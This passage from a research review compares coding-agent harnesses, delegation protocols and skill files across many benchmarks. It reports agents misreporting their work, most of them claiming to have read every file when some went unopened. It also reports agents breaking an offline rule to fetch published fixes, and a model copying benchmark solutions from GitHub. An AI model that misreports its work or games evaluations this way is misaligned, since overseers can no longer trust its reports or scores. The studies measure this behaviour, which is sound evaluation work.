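| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

These models lost an average of about 25% of the content over 20 interactions, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. A test that stopped after two interactions would have missed most of this loss and some of the differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

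Most of the loss comes from occasional large drops, although the averages look like a steady decline. About 80% of it occurred in round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, and even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the sequences contained at least one of these. Someone who found the first few documents intact would have little reason to expect the later failure. The loss also depends on the type of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed 20 interactions with essentially no loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. Schmalbach's perfect success rate may therefore be partly due to his choice of short coding tasks.

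Laban and colleagues also ran four GPT models in a simple harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower than when they received the documents directly and wrote out the new versions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. With tools, the models read two to five times as much text, and they often wrote out whole files again when they could have edited them with code.

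This doesn't show that harnesses in general make editing worse. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and the harness as unrepresentative of production systems, which can add verification steps. The objection is reasonable, but the note reports no measurements of such a system. Also, half of the benchmark's interactions are reversals, which a real user would seldom request.

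The 25% figure is probably out of date as well. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on this benchmark in 16 months, and the results don't include later models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Long editing jobs were still a problem in July, when *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks, found that performance fell substantially as agents had to keep track of more steps.

The main limitation of DELEGATE-52 for studying protocols is that it varies the model but not the rules, so it can't show whether a rule such as "compare the new file with the old one before you return it" would prevent any of the damage.

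### Contracts as message fields

Prakash's LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) is a software message format for delegation. The experiments compared it with a simpler baseline modelled on A2A, using three small models from the Qwen and Llama families on one computer. The models ran inside an agent runtime called JamJet, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The paper mixes measured and simulated results.

| Result | LDP | Baseline | Basis |
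|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers, out of 10 | 6.80 | 7.43 | Measured |
| Time per easy task | 2.9 s | 34.8 s | Measured |
| Tokens per handover | 765 | 1,128 | Measured |
| Tokens over ten rounds | 12,990 | 16,010 | Measured |
| Unauthorised delegations detected | 96% | 6% | Simulated |
| Tasks completed despite a communication failure | 100% | 35% | Simulated |

As Prakash says, the simulated results follow from the fields and checks in each specification. A protocol with no field for a trust domain can't detect a breach of one, so the 96% and 6% describe the two designs and would be the same whatever the models did.

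In the measured results, LDP saved a lot of time on easy tasks because it sends them to the smallest model. Across all 30 tasks, however, it was slower than the baseline, averaging 85.6 seconds against 67.4. The difference in quality is too small to distinguish from noise.

One experiment, by Prakash, comes close to measuring the effect of a prompt's text. It tested two ways of choosing a model, each with a generic prompt and with one that described the model's role and the expected quality. The more detailed prompt changed the average score by 0.01 points. This shows no sign of a useful effect, but with 30 tasks per group and widely varying scores, it can't rule one out. The finding that misleading confidence scores made combined answers worse is also uncertain. The gap was 1.0 point on 15 tasks, and if the groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 points in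 the opposite direction to 2.7 points in the reported direction.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) adds explicit delegation contracts to the format, each with an objective, success criteria, a budget, a deadline and a failure policy. If an agent spends 8,200 tokens on a budget of 6,000, the client's software can reject the result and keep the output for inspection. The client runs this check after the work is finished, and an agent that doesn't recognise contracts carries on as usual.

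The experiments in that paper mostly test how to choose an agent when some exaggerate their own quality, not whether a contract changes what agents do. In a simulation with ten agents, choosing the highest self-reported score gave a quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. Random choice also did better in a check with real Claude models, scoring 9.30 out of 10 compared with 8.90, but the check covered only ten tasks. For the contracts themselves, Prakash measures only the overhead, which is 525 extra bytes per message and less than a microsecond of checking.

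### Telling an agent to delegate

A protocol may also need to specify whether an agent can pass work to subagents, the helper agents that some harnesses let it start. lorehq's *Delegation Study*, a public code repository archived in March 2026, tested seven versions of such an instruction over 280 sessions. The main agent was always Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the subagents were also Claude models. The six tasks involved fetching data from mock web services with deliberately misleading features, such as an address that returned an error.

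One version had neither subagents nor any instruction about them. The other six had subagents, and each used one of three strengths of wording, with or without a contract template. The weakest wording didn't mention delegation. The middle one said "You may delegate" and included a table matching subagents to tasks. The strongest said "You must delegate" and called not delegating a violation.

Delegation rose from 16.7% of sessions in the bare version to 100% with the strongest wording. These two versions also differ in the subagents available, so wording alone may not explain the whole increase. A better comparison starts from the version with subagents and no instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, lorehq reports an association between wording and outcome of 0.61 for the middle wording and 0.84 for the strongest. If these figures refer to delegation rates in groups of equal size, they imply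 that agents delegated in about 17% of sessions without an instruction and about 78% with the middle wording, which added permission and a table. On that reading, making subagents available changed almost nothing by itself, and the middle wording accounted for most of the increase.

The contract template had no statistically significant effect. With about 40 sessions per version, a difference would have to be nearly 20 percentage points to reach significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, and the template couldn't raise a rate that was already 100%. Correctness also had little room to improve, since it was between 97.9% and 100% in every version. The easiest task was to fetch data from an address given in full, and a subagent could probably add little to that.

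*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the 1,200-run experiment. Agents reviewed large collections of files containing planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents were instructed to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" in half of the runs and to do everything themselves in the other half. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code and three GPT models in Codex, with 100 runs per model under each instruction.

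All 600 agents told to delegate did so, and none of the 600 told not to delegate did. The researchers also ran the same tasks with a neutral prompt, so one can estimate the effect of the delegation order's text.

| Model | Delegated, neutral prompt | Delegated, told to | Defects reported, told not to delegate | Defects reported, told to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 100% | 27.7% | 53.7% |
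| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 100% | 54.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 0% | 100% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 0% | 100% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0% | 100% | 61.7% | 82.7% |

The claim about conduct holds here, since all six configurations obeyed. The text effect ranges from 39 points for Sonnet 5 to 100 for Opus 5 and the GPT models. Compared with working alone, delegation raised the share of defects reported by 26 points for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but by only 10 for GPT-5.6 terra.

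The zero for Opus 5 probably reflects an instruction in Claude Code rather than the model's default behavior. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report saying that version 2.1.219, the version they tested, instructs Opus 5 not to call subagents unless the user requests it, but gives Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 no such instruction.

Agents that delegated were no more honest about gaps in their reviews. When agents had left at least one file unopened, 80.7% of those working alone hid the gap or claimed to have read everything, compared with 93.8% of those that delegated. But delegation also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the more difficult ones. As a share of all runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. A team deciding whether to require subagents should probably give more weight to this drop across all runs,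 but an agent's claim to have read every file is unreliable whether or not it delegates.

An order to delegate is unusually easy to follow because one tool call satisfies it. When delegation is optional, the agent has more to decide. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), where delegation was optional, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex started between 4 and 20 subagents, but in 29 of 30 runs the subagents wrote no code. When the prompt named the tool, Grok 4.6 in Claude Code delegated three times, only for exploration, and gained nothing from it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that Codex usually kept no more than about three subagents active at once, while the average across three coding agents, including Codex, reached almost 22 on the hardest tasks. A conformance rate that counts any use of a subagent would miss these differences in how many subagents are used,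 what they do and whether they help.

### What a single-vendor study can show

Schmalbach's study and lorehq's both used only Claude models in Claude Code, so they can show that the delegation text has an effect in that setting. Schmalbach tested two models, which makes it less likely that the effect is a quirk of one of them. It is reasonable to conclude that asking for known limitations makes Claude agents in Claude Code much more likely to state them, at least on small coding jobs.

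Neither study can show how much of that effect depends on Claude's training and how much on Claude Code. Harnesses also change over time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that new releases often changed the built-in instructions without a documented reason.

Some protocols can't move to another product without editing. lorehq's middle wording refers to subagents by name, and those names mean nothing in a harness where nobody has defined them. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex gives the model tools for starting, messaging and closing subagents, while OpenCode offers fixed roles such as "plan" and "explore", each with its own permissions. Anyone who adapts the table to these systems is testing a slightly different text.

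The experiment by Smyth and colleagues goes further, since a plain order to delegate worked with two vendors' models. But each vendor's models ran only in that vendor's product, so the differences in benefit could come from the models or the harnesses. The experiment also tested only that one order. No study here tests whether an agent stops and asks when a file is missing, which is rule 4 of the running example and perhaps the rule delegators would most like to rely on.

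Repeating Schmalbach's study with a GPT model in Codex would be cheap, but it would need more runs than the original. If 80% of the contract reports again stated their limitations, 30 reports from each vendor would give a 95% interval of about −20 to +20 percentage points for the difference between vendors.

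## Harness swaps: the same model in different software

A harness swap, which changes the harness but keeps the model and tasks fixed, can remove the ambiguity in Smyth and colleagues' results. Several teams have done this, mostly with coding agents, and they disagree about how much the harness matters. In some comparisons the same model solves twice as many tasks in one harness as in another, while in others a swap changes the results no more than running the same agent twice.

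### The evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, changing the harness often changes the score more than changing the model does. Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix real bugs from open-source projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread among the six leading models in the standard harness.

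They also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness did not compress long conversations, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
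| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

All three models improved at each step, for a total gain of 8.5 to 13 points, which is good evidence that these features helped. But Zhang and colleagues made the weakest harness weak on purpose, and few people would switch to it.

Outside software engineering, *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where genes are active within a tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in an agent called Latch. Each figure averages three runs, and the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest are far apart. However, LatchBio, which owns Latch, also built the benchmark, and developers who know a set of problems this well can fit their tools and prompts to it, even unintentionally. Some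 of the gain may also come from getting the model to take more steps. In the basic harness, Opus took fewer than three steps on average, and it passed 26% of the time when it took one step and 50% when it took six or more.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) compared 18 pairings of models with lightweight coding harnesses and reports the largest difference between harnesses. The share of tasks a single model solved varied by up to 44 percentage points depending on the harness.

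### The evidence for small effects

Most harness comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, so readers can't tell how much of a gap is due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used repeat runs to measure this. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness whose only tool runs shell commands. They used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 hardest and the other 447.

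Two runs of an unchanged configuration typically had different outcomes on about 13% of the hard tasks, with one run solving the task and the other failing it. The rate was also about 13% for two runs of the same model in different harnesses. Changing the model raised it to 26%. The highest-scoring harness varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

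Even if two harnesses solve the same number of tasks, one might reliably solve certain tasks that the other doesn't. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models by looking at whether a task that only one harness solved in the first round was solved by the same harness in the second. Of 12 tasks that only one harness solved in each round, five were solved by the same harness both times and seven by a different one, which is about what chance would produce.

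*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a repaired, 642-task version of SWE-bench Pro. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model for 2.7%. Both shares would probably be higher on harder tasks, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 95% or more in every harness, leaving little room for variation.

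*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents sort scattered notes and documents into folders, and its scores show no such ceiling. Nine models working in five harnesses had overall scores from 52.5 to 83.2 out of 100. The models' averages spanned 27 points, but no harness moved the average by as much as one point. The largest gap between harnesses for a single model was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. This gap is probably real, because three repeats of one configuration differed by at most 0.4 points. Still, each task involves only a few dozen short files, which any working harness can list, read and move.

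### Testing for equivalence

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with any vendor's models. The 80 tasks came from private code and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. This is not necessarily another finding that the harness makes no difference.

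The equivalence test described earlier shows why it isn't. The table shows whether the whole 90% interval lies within five points of zero for Arjmandi's two comparisons and for Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on the larger task set. Arjmandi's 90% intervals are approximate because they are converted from the 95% intervals in the paper.

| Study | Model | Difference, in points | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
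|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.25 | −8.6 to +6.1 | Not shown |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | +1.25 | −3.5 to +6.0 | Not shown |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 | Yes |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 | Yes |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | 0.0 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 | Yes |

The estimated differences are all about the same size but vary in precision. Arjmandi's data for Opus 4.8 are compatible with a solve rate anywhere from eight points lower to six points higher with Anthropic's harness, and Arjmandi says the intervals don't establish equivalence. The intervals are wide partly because Arjmandi used 80 tasks, compared with roughly 400 or more in Liu and Han's rows. Arjmandi's way of choosing tasks also widened them. Tasks on which the two vendors' products had disagreed in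 a trial run made up 9% of the full collection but 30% of the final 80, and an agent is especially likely to solve such a task in one run and fail it in the next. At this level of noise, a study would need about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, even if the true difference were zero.

An average near zero can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on the 61 repository tasks and 24 points better on the 19 contest tasks, which nearly cancel in the average. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the results, and 19 tasks is very few, so the split may not replicate. But a team that only maintains existing code would care about the repository result rather than the average.

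Liu and Han's result for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is stronger. Averaged over the four models, the difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A weakness is that they tightened the margin from ten points to five after collecting most of the data for the two Qwen models. A stricter margin makes the claim harder to support, so I wouldn't discount the result much, but one interval reaches −4.7, so a margin of four would have failed. With Opus 5.5 the whole interval lies above zero, so Claude Code may be slightly better there, though still within the margin.

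OpenCode did not pass the same test with the Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, its solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than with the other two harnesses. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported an earlier version of the study, with five models, in which two harnesses were equivalent and the third did worse. Only the two Qwen models had then run on the larger task set. Liu and Han have since added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, and the new results show that OpenCode was a worse match for Qwen rather than a worse harness in general. With both added models, it is within five points of the other harnesses, and with the DeepSeek model it beats mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

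### Why the findings differ

Chance explains some of the smaller gaps, but it can't explain a fall from 68% to 34%. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores differed by up to 6 points across ten runs of one unchanged configuration. In their own data, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant within that run, so a team that had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

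The choice of models and harnesses to compare matters more. Zhang and colleagues report that the variance in scores was 7.8 times as large across harnesses as across models. But they had picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and the variance between them was only 2.4 squared points. If repeat runs of these models disagree on about 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's study, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.2 between three equally good models. The models were practically tied, so almost any harness effect would have looked large by comparison. Ou and colleagues, by contrast, compared complete harnesses and models of very different strength. Neither ratio is much help in judging a particular switch that someone is considering.

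Leaderboard entries often differ in more than the harness, for example in web access. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked GitHub. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. It isn't known whether web access contributed to the 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5, but it alone could produce a gap of that size. The software that connects a harness to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connector and 73.4% with a full one.

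A single setting can also make a pairing fail. OpenCode's losses with Qwen3.8-27B seem to come partly from a limit on the length of each response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when it hit this limit. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended at the limit, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the limit was a cause, although a gain of that size could be due to chance.

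The harness also matters more when the model has a small context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using a model with a 20,480-token window. The configuration that shortened old tool results and stepped in when work stalled solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the one that kept everything solved 43. Claude Code's built-in instructions and tool definitions, at about 16,600 tokens, would fill most of such a window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also found, across 176 settings, that managing the context helps more as the window shrinks, and that ready-made tools help models that are weaker at using shell commands.

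Step limits might explain another apparent conflict. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness did badly, while mini-SWE-agent, also minimal, kept up with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps, whereas Liu and Han allowed 300, and mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps on the hard tasks with one of the DeepSeek models. A minimal harness may need more steps to reach the same result, but nobody has tested this directly.

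It is unclear whether harnesses matter less as models improve. The widest gaps in InfoOrgBench and SWE-Bench Pro V2 belong to weaker models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Inkling), and SpatialBench used models from late 2025. But strong models often score near the maximum, where gaps have to be small.

Swapping harnesses will probably change task success by only a few points if the model is current and has plenty of context, and the harness is mainstream and properly set up. A particular pairing of model and harness can still do 5 to 15 points better or worse, and there is no good way to predict which pairings will. Such pairings would also help explain why inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two harnesses rank the same models, varied so much between benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' data.

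### The same success rate with different conduct

These studies score the finished task. A correct patch passes the hidden tests whether or not the agent ran the test suite, stayed within its list of files or reported what it hadn't checked. Most protocol rules cover those behaviors, so equal success rates don't show that agents follow the rules equally often.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that agents worked very differently across harnesses but had similar success rates. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, once on each of 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, from 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode with the Qwen model.

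The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's totals average only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, but a harness normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn. In Liu and Han's study, even mini-SWE-agent sent about 830 tokens of instructions and tool definitions before any conversation. Goose's count therefore seems to omit most of the repeated text, which the other two harnesses include. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses report tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals come from the same kind of record, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

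Other studies still show that changing the harness can change cost a lot while barely affecting success. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, although the two harnesses solved 41 and 36 of 90 attempts, a difference that chance could easily explain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost per task differed by only 8% across harnesses. *Pairing Matters* reports 9- to 18-fold differences in tokens per solved task, but also much larger differences in success.

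For a protocol, the way agents failed is more informative than the cost. The table shows how Vats and Golev's 50 runs ended in each configuration. (It counts one or two fewer solved tasks in some rows than their headline success rates imply.)

| Harness | Model | Solved | Reasoning failure | Accepted a wrong solution | Limit, hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 23 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
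| Goose | MiniMax | 17 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 22 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| OpenHands | Qwen | 25 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax | 21 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

Agents accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs in OpenHands and in none of the 200 runs elsewhere, a pattern that held for both models. Vats and Golev interpret this as a tendency for agents to keep working towards an answer in OpenHands, whereas agents in Goose stop when they are stuck. Goose and OpenCode differ less clearly, since reasoning failures were the most common kind in both. Some of the pattern also reflects the set-up, since OpenCode had no turn limit and its agents could not fail by reaching one. *Pairing Matters* attributes failures to the pairing of model and harness, with the harness strengthening, weakening or redirecting a tendency that the model already has. Two models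 are too few to decide between these accounts, but on either one, a user who changes harness should expect a different mix of failures.

The four rules of the running example would probably not hold equally well after a harness swap. The evidence is encouraging for rule 1, which allows the agent to edit only listed files. Liu and Han compared the sets of source files edited in two runs of the same task and scored their overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.80 for repeat runs, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a change of model. Changing the harness therefore had no detectable effect on which files the agent edited. However, none of these agents had been given a list of files they were allowed to edit.

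Whether an agent follows rule 2, on running the tests, depends on what the harness permits. In Dan and colleagues' study, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, its default. If the test suite takes two minutes, the agent has to run it in the background and check the result later, and some agents will presumably run only part of it or give up. The same model with the same instructions might follow the rule in OpenCode, which had no such limit. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of their time testing, building and checking code in every harness, so this habit seems to depend largely on the model.

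Rule 3 requires a report, and an agent that is cut off doesn't write one. Arjmandi limited each run to 20 minutes. With Opus 4.8, the limit cut off 32 of 160 runs in deepagents and only one in Anthropic's harness. Other runs ended in errors, leaving 126 that finished normally in deepagents and 150 in Anthropic's harness. If only those runs end with a report, conformance with rule 3 could not exceed 79% in deepagents and 94% in Anthropic's harness, however well the model follows instructions. Yet 11 of the 32 interrupted runs had already produced a patch that passed the hidden tests, so they count as successes.

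These experiments provide the least evidence about rule 4, on stopping to ask. An agent that stopped with a question would fail the task, and a developer who tunes a harness on such benchmarks has reason to discourage questions. Arjmandi also switched off the vendor harnesses' approval and sandboxing layers so that every agent worked under the same restrictions. This made the comparison of success fairer, but it removed the parts of a harness that most affect an agent's authority.

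Breaking a rule can sometimes raise the score. In Liu and Han's early runs, the prompt told agents to work offline, but they could still reach the web. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and enforced the offline condition at the network layer instead of relying on agents to follow the prompt.

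## The same written instructions in different products

The harness comparisons asked agents to fix bugs without giving them a protocol to follow. Several other studies gave agents from different vendors the same instruction file or the same skill (a packaged procedure that an agent loads when it judges the procedure relevant). Their results are hard to interpret unless the text reached the model, and products differ in how they find and load it.

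### Whether the text reaches the model

Many coding agents read AGENTS.md, a plain text file at the root of a project that lists build commands, conventions and boundaries. OpenAI created the format for Codex, and other products later adopted it. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md instead. Anthropic recommends a one-line import or a link so that both files provide the same instructions (Griffiths, *Measuring AGENTS.md*, 2026). If a project has only AGENTS.md, Claude Code runs without the protocol, and a tester may wrongly conclude that Claude ignores the rules.

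Codex also reads only 32 KiB of instructions by default, roughly 8,000 tokens, and cuts off the rest. A page of rules easily fits, but the limit applies to all of a project's instruction files together. If the existing files take up 31 KiB and a 2 KiB protocol comes last, Codex drops the second half of the protocol. In the running example, that would probably remove rule 4, which covers stopping to ask. Users can raise the limit in the settings.

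At the start of a session, the harness shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, which the model uses to decide whether to open the full instruction file, SKILL.md. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills, where the median description is 67 tokens long and the median instruction file 2,857. Lee and colleagues cite a study of 600 skills in which 64 had descriptions that didn't trigger the skill at all.

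The source-code study *Harness Engineering* found support for SKILL.md in nine of its eleven harnesses, but this doesn't guarantee that a harness will find a particular file. Lee and colleagues have to put identical files in one folder for Claude Code and in another for Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that the harness also determines how it presents skill descriptions and how many fit in the context. Any of these settings can prevent the model from seeing a skill on the disk.

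The text can also affect runs that are supposed to lack it. Claude Code can save notes the agent writes for itself and reload them in later sessions. An agent that ran the tests because the protocol required it might leave a note to do so again, and a later run without the protocol would then follow the rule too. Dong and colleagues prevent this in runs meant to have memory off by starting each one with a new session, folder and memory store.

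Before scoring conformance, an experimenter can check that the protocol reached the model. For a protocol in an instruction file, the experimenter records the first request that the harness sends to the model in every configuration, once with the protocol and once without it. The two requests should differ only in the protocol's text, and the protocol's last line should be present, which rules out truncation. Lee and colleagues plan this comparison for sentences they add to the harness's built-in instructions. Codex has no option for adding to those instructions, so they have to copy them, append the sentence and supply the result as a replacement. On long jobs, later requests need checking too, because the harness may have condensed the conversation before the agent writes its report.

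The first request should contain the skill's name and description, and the log should then show that the agent received the skill file. In Claude Code and OpenCode the agent calls a skill tool, while in Codex and Pi it reads the file with an ordinary command. Lee and colleagues count a partial read as opening the skill. That is enough for their question, but a test of a protocol should require a full read, because the unread part may contain the stopping rule.

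If the harness never offered the skill, the set-up was faulty and the experimenter should repeat the run. If the agent saw the description but did not open the file, the run belongs in the results, because users will have the same problem. Conformance is then worth reporting both over all runs and among the runs that opened the file. Suppose agents in one product open the skill in 60% of runs and conform in 90% of those, while agents in another open it in 95% and conform in 85% of those. If, in both products, 20% of the runs that don't open the skill still conform, the overall rates are 62% and 82%. Users of the second product would therefore see conformance much more often, even though the first does slightly better among runs that opened the file.

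A protocol that should apply to every job is therefore safer in an instruction file or the prompt than in a skill. An agent about to fix a bug has little reason to open a skill about missing files.

### How much the same skills help in each harness

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations on 87 tasks, three times with skills and three times without. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding, and the skill named the standard statistical method. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

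Fifteen of the 18 configurations used OpenHands, and only three models also ran in a second harness, each in its vendor's own. The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent opened a skill supplied with the task.

| Model | Harness | Success without | Success with | Gain, in points | Skill opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
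| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |

The skills helped all three models more in their vendor's harness, by 4 to 7 points. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because each difference has a margin of error of about 12 points if the runs are treated as independent. Using the same tasks in both harnesses makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to settle the question for any single model.

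The explanation also seems to vary by model. For Gemini, the obvious candidate is delivery, because it opened a skill in only 54% of its OpenHands runs. It succeeded in 68.7% of the runs where it opened one and, calculating from the published figures, in about 34% of the runs where it didn't, which is almost exactly its success rate without skills. This is consistent with unread text having no effect, although agents may also be more likely to open a skill on tasks where it helps.

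Claude opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands but still gained more from them in Claude Code, so delivery can't explain that result. With skills, GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well in its two harnesses. The gain was larger in Codex because its performance without skills was lower there.

Changing the model also changed the gain. Within OpenHands, the gains of two models differed by 7.5 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the same model in two harnesses. Chance inflates both figures, so it isn't clear whether the model or the harness matters more.

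Li and colleagues also report a failure to deliver instructions that could easily be mistaken for badly written instructions. When agents wrote their own skills and then worked with only those, success fell 8 to 12 points below the rate without any skills. But in 10 of the 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never mentioned the new skills. Skills that the agents didn't read can't have lowered those scores, so at least part of the loss in these two products may have come from something else in the set-up. The researchers chose the audited runs for their extreme results, so the share of unread skills may be lower overall.

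### Following the instructions and finishing the task

Like the harness comparisons, SkillsBench scores only the finished work, so its gains say little about conformance.

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, scored goal completion and instruction-following separately. They generated 1,000 tasks from about 500 public skills and tested 19 models. One skill concerns Hugging Face's command-line tool, whose command changed from "huggingface-cli" to "hf", and the task is to repair an outdated script. Goal completion measures whether the repaired script exists and downloads the right model, while instruction-following measures whether the old command is gone and whether the script authenticates in the prescribed way. Six of the models scored as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100 for each measure.

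| Model | Harness | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Goal, without skill | Goal, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | Claude Code | 51.2 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 48.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 95.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 56.5 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
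| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 51.9 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 95.6 |

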